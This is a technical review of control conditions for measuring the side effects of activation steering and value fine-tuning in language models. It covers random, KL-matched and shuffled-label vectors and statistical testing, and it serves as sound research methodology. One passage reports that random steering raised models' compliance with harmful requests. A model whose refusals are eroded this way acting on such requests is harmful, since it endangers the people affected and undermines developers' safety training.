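# Control Conditions for Measuring the Side Effects of Activation Steering and Value Fine-Tuning

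## What a control has to rule out

Activation steering and value fine-tuning change how a language model behaves after its developer has trained it. Steering adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it runs. Value fine-tuning trains the model further on examples meant to alter its values, preferences or personality traits. Researchers use both methods for goals such as making models more honest or less inclined to flatter the user, but both also tend to change behavior that nobody meant to change. To measure how much of that change comes from the edit, a researcher has to compare the edited model with a control.

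In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) toward one safety goal at a time and scored them on a benchmark of 18 datasets, which range from flattery to science questions. One goal was to reduce hallucination, the invention of facts. The models' political answers also moved, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, although this goal did not involve politics. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 21% and 19%.) These figures do not support the conclusion that a vector against hallucination carries political content, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

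### How steering, fine-tuning and prompting change a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of activations for each token through a stack of layers. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how each layer changes those activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

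Steering leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + cv$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $c$ is a coefficient. A larger $c$ gives a stronger push, and a negative $c$ pushes the opposite way.

Where does $v$ come from? The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and one showing its opposite. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. Each question goes through the model twice, once with the letter of the "yes" answer at the end and once with the letter of the "no" answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations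 at that letter:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels the question's contribution. The result should be the difference between showing the behavior and not showing it, but it will also include anything else that differs systematically between the halves. For example, the activations always separate by answer letter, so if "A" were usually the corrigible answer in a dataset, the resulting vector would partly represent the letter A.

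Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, this raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. For each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the desired answers, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers more likely. After many steps, the model may compute something different on any input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data. Unlike steering, fine-tuning provides no single vector to inspect and no coefficient to turn down afterwards.

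Prompting, by contrast, changes the activations only by adding text to the model's input. In the same Llama 2 model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asking for corrigible answers raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79 without a vector. Quite different methods can therefore produce the same trait.

### Target effect, spillover and dose

The target effect is the change in the behavior that the researchers set out to change. Spillover is a change in any other behavior, measured against a stated control. If $S_b(M)$ is the score of model $M$ on an off-target behavior $b$, then

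$$\text{spillover}_b = S_b(\text{edited}) - S_b(\text{control})$$

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, draw nearly the same distinction under the names self-effect and cross-effect.

Most papers take the unedited model as the control, often without saying that they have made a choice. But any other condition can fill that slot, and a line of algebra shows what changes when it does. For a control $C$ and the unedited model $U$,

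$$S_b(\text{edited}) - S_b(U) = \left[S_b(\text{edited}) - S_b(C)\right] + \left[S_b(C) - S_b(U)\right]$$

The left side is the figure usually reported. The last bracket is the part of that figure that also appears under the control, without the edit. When the control is the unedited model, that bracket is zero by definition, so the whole change counts as spillover from the edit.

Dose also needs a definition, because strong edits of almost any kind change more than weak ones. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. When they removed this filter, the off-target change often more than doubled.

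Dose is the strength of an edit by a stated measure. One measure is the length of the added vector, $\lVert cv \rVert$. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides that length by the typical length of the model's own activations at the same layer, which makes doses comparable across layers and models. Another measure is off-target KL, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. For fine-tuning, researchers can count training steps.

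These measures can disagree. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Sometimes two edits have no dose in common. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on trait data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering the original models never reached that range, so the two methods could not be compared at equal trait strength.

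### Four causes of an off-target change

To measure political shifts, Siu and colleagues asked each model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion and recorded how often it chose the left-leaning one. They report every political result as a difference from the same model without steering. None of their five steering methods or three settings uses a random or shuffled vector. So the comparison shows that the answers changed while the model was being steered, but at least four things could have caused the change.

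A control has to rule out the possibility that pushing the activations equally far in an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction moved the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. There are hints of this in the benchmark too. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared off-target change that Siu and colleagues measured outside politics, which is roughly what one would expect if much of it were general damage to the model. Across the steering runs, Llama-3.1-8B also failed to give a valid written answer to about two thirds of the political questions, so the researchers scored which of the two options had the higher probability instead. Disturbing the activations may easily change which option is more probable when the model would have given neither.

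**The procedure that built the edit.** A steering vector comes from particular examples in a particular format, and a fine-tuned model comes from a particular training recipe. These choices can have effects of their own, regardless of the trait the researchers targeted. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a case in which three structured comparison vectors moved a Qwen model at least as far as the vector for the intended task, while a random vector of the same length moved it much less. A researcher who used only the random vector as a control would have concluded that the effect was specific to the intended task. For fine-tuning, Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on data unrelated to safety can make a model less safe.

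**The trait itself may cause the side effect, however the trait was produced.** Suppose a model hallucinates less because it has become reluctant to endorse claims it cannot support. It might then also respond differently to political opinions, whether the reluctance came from a vector, from training or from an instruction in the prompt. The shift would be real but not specific to steering, and anyone who wanted the more cautious model would have to accept it.

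The remaining possible source of a side effect is the particular edit, meaning the specific vector, layer or training set. Siu and colleagues provide a suggestive example. They steered Llama-3.1-8B against unsupported factual claims with a CAA vector and, separately, with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The PCA vector also made the model contradict supplied documents less often, while the CAA vector made it do so more often. The model and the goal were the same, so the trait alone cannot account for both results. But the two vectors came from different procedures, and comparing them with the unsteered model cannot show whether the procedure or the individual vector made the difference.

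Siu and colleagues chose the coefficient by searching the integers from −3 to 3 for the best performance on validation questions. For CAA against unsupported claims, the search selected +2 in Llama and Qwen but −3 in Gemma. The edit labeled "less hallucination" therefore added the vector in two models and subtracted it in the third, which could help explain political shifts in opposite directions.

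Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about why a method has its side effects, so these points are not a criticism of the benchmark. But a reader would be mistaken to treat a difference from the unsteered model as a property of the hallucination vector.

Different controls remove different causes:

| Control | Causes the comparison removes | Causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
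| Unedited model | None | All four |
| Norm-matched random vector (random direction, same length) | Disturbance, with dose as vector length | Procedure, trait, particular edit |
| Random vector with the same off-target KL | Disturbance, with dose as output change | Procedure, trait, particular edit |
| Shuffled-label vector (same examples, positive and negative labels swapped at random) | Disturbance; procedure, including the choice of examples | Trait, particular edit |
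| Unrelated-concept vector (same method, different concept) | Disturbance; procedure, except the choice of examples | Trait, particular edit, subject matter of the examples |
| Neutral fine-tuning (same recipe, data meant to teach no value) | Disturbance from training; the recipe | Trait, particular edit, prompts and format of the data |
| Paired training set (same prompts and format, different answers or framing) | Disturbance from training; recipe, prompts and format | Trait, particular edit |
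| Prompted persona (unedited model told to show the trait) | Trait, if the prompt produces it to the same degree | Disturbance, procedure, particular edit |

The table describes ideal cases. In practice, a shuffled-label vector can still point partly along the real one, and a prompt may produce a weaker version of the trait than training does. Even in the ideal case, no single control rules out disturbance, procedure and trait together. Attributing a side effect to one particular vector therefore requires at least two controls, such as a shuffled-label vector and a prompted persona. A persona is no stricter a control than a random vector, because it rules out a different explanation and not the one that a random vector rules out.

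### Scoring the control on the off-target measures

Many steering papers include random or shuffled vectors, but they usually use them to check the effect on the target behavior. Luo and colleagues explicitly state that this is their question. A steered model might seem less sycophantic because the vector captures the intended concept, because it disrupts the model broadly, because of an artifact of how the vector was constructed, or because the model has become inclined to oppose the user. Their controls help distinguish between these explanations for the steered behavior, but they were not designed to explain changes in anything else.

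Raj's study shows that the two questions can have different answers. It tests CAA on four models and seven behaviors, with norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls. The real vectors raised the probability of the answer matching the steered behavior by an average of 0.124, while the controls' effects stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the target effect depends on the vector's direction.

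Raj did not test the side effects this way. The study first selected steering strengths that kept losses on three protected benchmarks within 3 percentage points, and then measured two abilities outside that set. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 individual conditions showed a statistically supported drop. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63%. Both figures are differences from the unsteered model, as are Raj's measurements of how steering one behavior changes another. The study does not test whether a random vector with the same off-target KL would have lowered math accuracy as much. The loss in text prediction does rise closely with dose (a rank correlation of 0.819), as would be expected if it depended mainly on the size of the disturbance.

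A control that doesn't change the target behavior can still have side effects. For example, a random steering vector can leave a model's sycophancy unchanged but make it considerably worse at arithmetic. Increasing sycophancy takes a fairly specific change that few random directions produce, whereas a long calculation can be disrupted in many ways.

Controls sometimes affect even the trait being steered. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) scored random and shuffled vectors on the steered trait and on coherence. In 8 of 10 cases, these vectors lowered judged sycophancy, whereas the real vector raised it. Panickssery and colleagues had no random vector in their main comparisons, but they did compare CAA with system prompts and fine-tuning on the behaviors they were steering. They tested separately for lost capabilities on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where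 steering had little effect.

Ong and colleagues come closer to providing the evidence that a claim about side effects needs. They steered about 50 behaviors in each of three models, and a judge model scored every output on 67 behaviors using a four-point scale. Steering with random directions changed scores on the judged behaviors by only about 0.007, while the median statistically significant side effect of a real vector was 0.20 to 0.25. Disturbance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the side effects in these models at these doses.

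The steering procedure itself is harder to rule out as a cause. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects across all the behaviors that Ong and colleagues steered. When they removed that pattern, about half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged. But where the pattern dominates, a vector for an unrelated concept would probably have produced much the same change, and a random direction would not have revealed this.

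## Random vectors of the same length

The easiest way to control for disturbance is to use a random vector, which requires no examples or labels. Luo and colleagues describe this comparison as the standard evidence that a steering effect comes from the intended concept. How informative it is depends on how the researcher defines equal steering strength and how many random directions they test.

### Drawing a random direction

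Suppose a steering run adds the vector $cv$ at layer 20, to every token after the prompt. To build the control, the researcher draws $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where $d$ is the number of activations per token. These numbers form a vector $z$, which the researcher rescales to the length of the real one:

$$r = \lVert cv \rVert \, \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Drawing the numbers from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. Numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would fill a cube, so the vectors would point toward its corners too often. The researcher then adds $r$ at layer 20 to the same tokens, using the same prompts and scoring, and repeats the procedure with a new $z$ as many times as the budget allows.

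A random vector needs to be added at the same token positions as the steering vector, which is easy to overlook. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds its main steering vector once, at the last token before the answer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* adds its vector at the end of the prompt and again at every token of a story of about 1,200 tokens. A random vector added once would not be a matched control for a steering vector added about 1,200 times, even if the two had exactly the same length.

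The similarity between a random direction and the real one is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. Since every random direction is equally likely, we can rotate the coordinate system to put the real vector along the first axis without changing the result. If we also scale the random vector to length 1, the cosine is its first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each square averages $1/d$ and the cosine averages zero, so the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

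Three of the four models that Raj tested have $d = 4{,}096$, so the cosine between a random direction and the real vector has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random directions then make an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees with the real vector, and fewer than one in a billion have a cosine above 0.1. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, where $d$ is 5,120, which matches the formula $1/\sqrt{d}$.

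Random vectors therefore sample only directions almost perpendicular to the real vector, so they cannot show what a vector pointing partly the same way would do. Some researchers also remove the part of the random vector that lies along the real one, but this changes very little, because that part accounts for only 1/4,096 of the squared length on average.

Perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all produce similar behavior in the same language model. A random vector perpendicular to the real steering vector may therefore change behavior too, so researchers have to test whether it does.

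### Equal length is not equal disturbance

The length of the added vector does not settle what happens to the activation. For an activation $h$ and an added vector $a$ at an angle $\theta$ to it,

$$\lVert h + a \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert \cos\theta$$

Take an activation of length 100 and an added vector of length 50:

| Cosine between added vector and activation | New length | Turn |
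|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 150.0 | 0° |
| 0.3 | 124.5 | 22.5° |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 111.8 | 26.6° |
| −0.3 | 97.5 | 29.3° |
| −1 (opposite direction) | 50.0 | 0° |

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation too, for the same reason that it is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so its effect is always close to the middle row. A steering vector can match any row, and the row can change from token to token. Activations also differ in length between tokens, which changes the angle even for a perpendicular vector. A perpendicular vector of length 50 turns an activation of length 100 by 26.6 degrees and one of length 80 by 32 degrees.

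*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether turning an activation and changing its length have separate effects, using seven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The study first examined how the models represent concepts such as positive sentiment. Simple classifiers recognized a concept about as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the original activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. The models therefore represent the concept mostly in the direction of the activation.

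Aparin and Gaintseva then compared two steering methods that turn each activation to the same direction and differ only in its resulting length. At high strengths, the method that kept the original length raised perplexity much more, and lowered MMLU accuracy more, than the method that let the length grow. In a further test, making strongly turned activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered concepts changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers hypothesize that a longer activation leaves more room for everything else the model has to represent at that token.

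Length does not always matter this much. Shrinking each steered activation back to its original length in ordinary CAA gave very similar results. But the experiments show that two edits with the same effect on the target can have different side effects because of a quantity that $\lVert cv \rVert$ does not fix. A researcher who uses random vectors can calculate and report the turn and the final length for both the real and random vectors with almost no extra effort.

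Matching both perfectly would still leave the problem Luo and colleagues raised, that models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that typically only 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length lies along the directions to which behavior is most sensitive. But steering with that part alone reversed the intended behavior in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

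In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, two vectors of equal length, added at the same place, differed in effect by a factor of more than 90. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms and split each into two parts, one along the few directions that most affect which answer letter the model prefers and the other containing everything else. They then stretched both parts to the length of the full vector. The letter-sensitive part shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.244, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The other part shifted them by 0.0026.

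Most random vectors resemble the ineffective part of the steering vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the letter-sensitive directions span 4 of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector has on average about 0.1% of its squared length there, compared with 18.5% for the steering vector. A random vector of the same length will therefore tend to disturb the model less than the steering vector does, at least on questions like these, and ordinary damage can then be mistaken for a specific side effect. This is why Luo and colleagues match off-target KL instead of length.

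### What random vectors do to behavior

A random vector can change a model's behavior even though its length is spread across many directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B wrote stories from a one-line prompt. A second model listed each story's main events and marked those that change a relationship between characters as "social". The steering vector came from a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the next event will be social. At each steering strength, OLMo wrote 100 stories without steering, 100 with the vector added, 100 with it subtracted and 100 with one random vector of the same length.

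The random vector lowered the share of social events, most at the two highest strengths. The table gives all effects in percentage points. The random vector's first two values are calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Strength | Random vector, against unsteered | Real vector added, against unsteered | Real vector added, against random | Real vector subtracted, against unsteered | Real vector subtracted, against random |
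|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.75 | +5.85 | +8.60 | −5.62 | −2.86 |
| 8 | −3.05 | +3.60 | +6.65 | −13.69 | −10.64 |
| 16 | −6.58 | +17.13 | +23.70 | −24.36 | −17.78 |
| 32 | −7.81 | +26.07 | +33.88 | −32.70 | −24.88 |

At the two highest strengths, the random vector produced about a quarter of the drop that subtracting the real vector did. The choice of control can also change the conclusion. At strength 8, stories steered by adding the real vector did not differ clearly from the unsteered stories (95% confidence interval −1.28 to 8.52), but the same stories did differ clearly from those steered with the random vector (1.91 to 11.14).

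Broken text does not explain this result. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, none of the stories written under the random vector was degenerate or lacked events.

Adding the social vector at strength 16 also had side effects. Compared with the unsteered stories, the share of events that change a character's inner state fell by 6.97 points, and the share that change the outside world fell by 9.76. Both drops are of the same order as the random vector's effect on social events. They may well be spillover from the social vector, but confirming that would require subtracting the random vector's effect on the same two kinds of event.

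These results all depend on a single random vector, which the paper describes as a limited control. The confidence interval around −6.58, from −11.16 to −1.92, reflects variation between stories and doesn't measure how much random vectors differ from one another. Another random vector might have raised the share of social events by 6.58 points instead of lowering it, and the effect of adding the real vector at strength 16 would then have been about +10.5 points instead of +23.7.

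Safety behavior can move as well: according to *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering can raise compliance with harmful requests from zero to 1–13%.

An observation from 2024 seems to suggest the opposite. In work on vectors trained to change a model's later activations as much as possible, random vectors of the same length mostly produced uninteresting rephrasings of the unsteered answer, if they changed it at all. Ong and colleagues' random directions likewise barely changed the 67 behaviors they scored.

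The findings are compatible because random vectors have weak effects for their length, but a sensitive enough measure can still detect them. The 2024 observation was an impression from reading individual answers, and nobody reading a single story would notice that social events had become 7 points rarer. If a random vector makes a model comply with 5% of harmful requests, 19 answers in 20 are still refusals, perhaps slightly reworded. Strength also matters, since the random vector in the story experiment did little at low strengths.

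### Why an average near zero proves little

Suppose a researcher tries many random vectors and finds that their average effect is zero. It is tempting to conclude that random vectors do nothing. The conclusion does not follow, and the reason is simple. For a small push $a$, the change in a behavior score $S$ is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx g \cdot a$$

where $g$ records how strongly the score responds to each activation. If a random vector $r$ raises the score by 8 points, then $-r$ lowers it by about 8 points, and the two are equally likely draws. The average over many draws will be close to zero however strongly each vector acts.

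Suppose five random vectors raise a model's agreement with left-leaning opinions by 8 points and five others lower it by 8. Their average effect is zero, so a steering vector that moves the score by 6 points would look large by comparison, even though every random vector moved it further.

Raj's results show a milder version of this. The random vectors' effects averaged almost zero, but only 72.5% of the steering vectors' effects exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the effects from 20 random draws. With 20 draws, that percentile normally lies between the two largest effects, so in the other 27.5% of cases, one or more random vectors did at least as well as the steering vector.

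Gao and colleagues' data show the same pattern for ten random vectors confined to the letter-sensitive directions. On average, these vectors hardly favored the letter that the full steering vector favors (an effect of 0.009, against 0.215). But they shifted the answer probabilities almost as much as the steering vector did, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.091 against 0.110. This divergence cannot be negative, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel in the average.

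Some side effects do not cancel out over random draws. If a push disrupts long calculations, both $r$ and $-r$ will lower arithmetic accuracy, and the average over many draws will fall too. Cancellation mainly affects scores that a push can move in either direction, such as political leaning, agreeableness or risk tolerance. People who worry about spillover from a value edit usually have these scores in mind.

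A paper should therefore report the whole distribution of the random vectors' effects on every off-target behavior, along with the real vector's rank among them. A top rank is weak evidence when there are few draws, because a real vector that was no different from a random one would still rank above all $K$ random vectors with probability $1/(K+1)$. That is 50% for one draw, 17% for five and just under 5% for twenty.

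Testing many behaviors at once requires more draws. With 18 off-target datasets and the simplest correction for multiple tests, a researcher needs at least 359 draws to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Luo and colleagues used 320 for a single behavior. Each draw requires running the full set of evaluations again, which helps explain why so many papers use only a handful.

### Beating random vectors with a letter

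With enough random draws and a full distribution, a researcher can show convincingly that a steering vector does more than a random one. That doesn't by itself show that the vector steers the intended concept. Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes steering the intended concept from merely beating random vectors.

The experiment used NormBank, a dataset of behaviors in particular settings, each labeled taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The CAA vectors were built from multiple-choice questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector meant to push answers from "taboo" toward "expected" might therefore represent expected behavior or just the letter C. Either would raise the same score, so the original format can't show which one the vector represents.

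So Gao and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and changed what the answer letters meant. For each vector, they also drew five random vectors of the same length and subtracted their effects. They then divided the average remaining shift by its spread across the test questions. In the original format, this standardized effect was 4.94, and it stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever random vector they subtracted. By the usual standard, this is a very clear success. But when they swapped A and C, so that A meant expected and C meant taboo, the effect was zero.

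The zero effect under the swapped letters is an average over 12 combinations of model and label pair, of which between 6 and 8 still had a positive effect and the rest a negative one. The vectors also contained some information about social norms, since the standardized effect was 5.49 when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters. The most likely explanation is that the vectors pushed the models toward both the intended label and the letter originally assigned to it, and the two effects roughly cancelled once the letters were swapped.

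On NormBank, averaged over four models, the vectors pushed harder toward the old letters than toward the intended labels under all five ways of reassigning the letters. On a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, they pushed harder toward the labels under all five. They also did so on NormBank in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, once Gao and colleagues varied the answer symbols and the order of the options as well.

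The random vectors failed to catch this because a random vector contains neither the concept nor the letter, so a steering vector that contains either will outperform it. The same is true of anything else that differs systematically between the two halves of the training examples, such as their length, their tone or how confident they sound. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend random vectors only as evidence that a score has moved in the format where it was measured. To find out what moved it, they recommend changing the answer format while keeping the vector fixed.

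Suppose a researcher uses lettered options to test whether a vector's effects spill over into politics, and the vector favors the letter C. If the conservative answer is C more often than the liberal one is, the vector will appear to make the model more conservative. This shift will also be larger than the shifts from random vectors, however many the researcher tries, because the effect is real, reproducible and specific to that vector. But the effect is a preference for a letter, unrelated to politics or to the value that the vector was supposed to install.

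Comparing vectors by their margin over random vectors can favor the worse one. Gao and colleagues built a second set of vectors by averaging over all six assignments of letters to labels, and rescaled them to the length of the originals. The new vectors depended less on the letters in every model. In the original format, their effect was smaller than that of the original vectors (1.26 compared with 4.62), but with answers in words it was larger (3.91 compared with 2.85). A researcher who tested both sets against random vectors in the original format alone would have kept the original vectors, which depended more on the letters.

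## Equal output change and shuffled labels

A random vector of the same length as the real steering vector has two weaknesses as a control. It usually disturbs the model less, and it isn't built from the same examples. Researchers can correct the first by scaling each random vector until it changes the model's output as much as the real vector does. They can correct the second by randomly swapping the examples' positive and negative labels and rebuilding the vector. Luo and colleagues use both controls in SteerCheck, their procedure for auditing steering vectors, and so does Raj. Their results seem to conflict at first. In SteerCheck, a vector against sycophancy did not outperform its shuffled versions, while in Raj's study the shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average.

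### Matching the change in output

To calculate off-target KL, write $p_0(y)$ for the unedited model's probability of token $y$ and $p_a(y)$ for its probability once the researcher adds the vector $a = cv$. Then

$$\kappa = \text{average over unrelated prompts of } \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_a(y)}$$

Luo and colleagues measure this over 16 tokens per prompt and accept any vector with $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11. If only two tokens were possible and the unedited model gave each 50%, a divergence of 0.1 would correspond to a shift to about 71% and 29%.

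Why doesn't equal length already guarantee equal $\kappa$? For a small vector $a$, we can expand the log probability of each token around the unedited model:

$$\log p_a(y) \approx \log p_0(y) + g_y \cdot a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^\top H_y\, a$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient, which records how fast the log probability of $y$ rises with each activation, and $H_y$ holds the second derivatives. Substituting this into the definition of $\kappa$ gives

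$$\kappa \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[g_y]\cdot a \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H_y]\, a$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens in proportion to $p_0$, and over prompts. The term with $g_y$ vanishes, because probabilities always add up to 1 and whatever some tokens gain, others lose. For the same reason, $-\mathbb{E}[H_y]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[g_y g_y^\top]$. This is the Fisher information matrix $F$, and the result is

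$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

$F$ is the covariance of the gradient of the log probability, as *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) defines it for a model's weights. The quantity $v^\top F v$ is large when the output is sensitive to changes in the direction of $v$. If $v$ has length 1, then $c$ is the length of the added vector, and $v^\top F v$ can still vary when $c$ is fixed.

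Suppose a toy model has two activations and $F$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.04. A push of length 0.2 along the first activation gives $\kappa = 0.08$, and the same push along the second gives 0.0008. Since $\kappa$ grows with the square of the length, the push along the second activation would have to be ten times longer to give the same $\kappa$ as the first.

Sensitivity varies far more between directions in real models than this. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated the corresponding matrix exactly for GPT-2 Small and found that the most and least sensitive directions differ by a factor of around ten million. For two models with 8 billion parameters, it estimates that nearly all the sensitivity at early and middle layers lies along fewer than about eight of 4,096 dimensions. A random vector has very little of its length along those few dimensions.

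Output measurements are consistent with this. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that random directions change the output more when they are drawn to match the variation in real activations than when they are drawn uniformly. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering against fabrication with a coefficient of −1.5 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 13.85, while six random vectors at the same coefficient gave perplexities between 5.67 and 5.85.

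The formula is only an approximation for small pushes, so in practice researchers search for the right coefficient. They find one coefficient that gives too little divergence and one that gives too much, then narrow the gap. Luo and colleagues run this search only on neutral prompts and without looking at the behavior score, so that they can't tune a control toward a convenient result. Raj uses 48 prompts, eight from each of the six non-target behaviors, and accepts a random vector if its divergence is within 10% of the real steering vector's. Overall, 94.7% of attempts met this criterion, but only 82% did in Mistral 7B.

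With $\kappa$ fixed, the expected change in a behavior score with gradient $g$ becomes

$$\Delta s \approx c\, g\cdot v = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{g \cdot v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Every vector now has the same factor of $\sqrt{2\kappa}$, so they can differ only in how far they move the behavior relative to how much they change the output.

### Swapping the labels

A KL-matched random vector still has no connection to the contrast examples. To build a control that does, the researcher takes the activation difference for each pair, $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, and flips a coin for each one. On tails, the difference changes sign. The shuffled-label vector is the average

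$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

which the researcher then rescales, to the real vector's length in Raj's study and to its off-target KL in SteerCheck. The questions, the answer format, the layer and the averaging all stay the same. Only the consistent labeling of one answer as positive is gone.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a different question, but the experiment shows what a shuffled-label control can add. He told models that an expert had picked a certain wrong answer, which made them choose that answer far more often. He then looked for a direction in the activations that carried this cue into the model's later explanation of its answer. In the most promising model, editing along the fitted direction had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry in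 all three runs. The random control alone would therefore have supported the claim that he had found such a direction, but a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

Luo and colleagues add a control that falls between random and shuffled vectors. They randomly combine the top eight directions from a principal component analysis. The resulting vectors stay in the part of activation space where activations vary most, but they carry no information about which answer was positive.

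Shuffling cannot reveal a feature that always accompanies the label. In SteerCheck's anti-sycophancy examples, every positive answer begins with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". The coin flip reverses the word together with the concept, so a vector that mainly represented the word "No" could outperform its shuffled versions just as a vector for resisting flattery could. Shuffling would fail to detect the letter-dependent vectors that Gao and colleagues built for the same reason.

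### The SteerCheck verdict

Luo and colleagues audited a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored it on 128 forced-choice items by how much it changed the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The vector widened the gap by 4.23. After fixing the pass criteria, they drew 320 vectors from each of the three control families and matched all 960 on off-target KL.

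| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above the real vector | Corrected p-value | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic (all directions equally likely) | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass |
| Shuffled-label | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | Fail |

The isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. So disturbing this model in an arbitrary direction tends to lower its sycophancy score, and the effects of different random vectors do not cancel out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also found that random and shuffled vectors mostly lowered sycophancy.

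If $k$ of $B$ control vectors do at least as well as the real one, then $p = (k+1)/(B+1)$. Holm's correction for three comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by three and leaves the largest unchanged. Here the smallest came from zero out of 320, which gives a corrected value of $3/321 = 0.0093$, just under the required 0.01. The largest came from four out of 320, which gives $5/321 = 0.0156$. This was a narrow failure, since the test would have passed if two shuffled vectors had scored above the real one instead of four. An earlier screen with 100 draws per family could not have passed at this level, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was $3/101$, or about 0.03.

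The vector also had to pass a test on the items it affected worst, because a good average can hide answers that moved sharply the wrong way. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest of the vector's 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, and compared it with the same figure for every control vector. The real vector's figure was −1.50, and it failed against all three control families, with corrected p-values of 0.97 (isotropic), 0.87 (principal-component) and 0.79 (shuffled). Luo and colleagues had not measured how reliably a good vector passes this test, so they treat the result as a failure to establish a specific effect, not as evidence that there is none.

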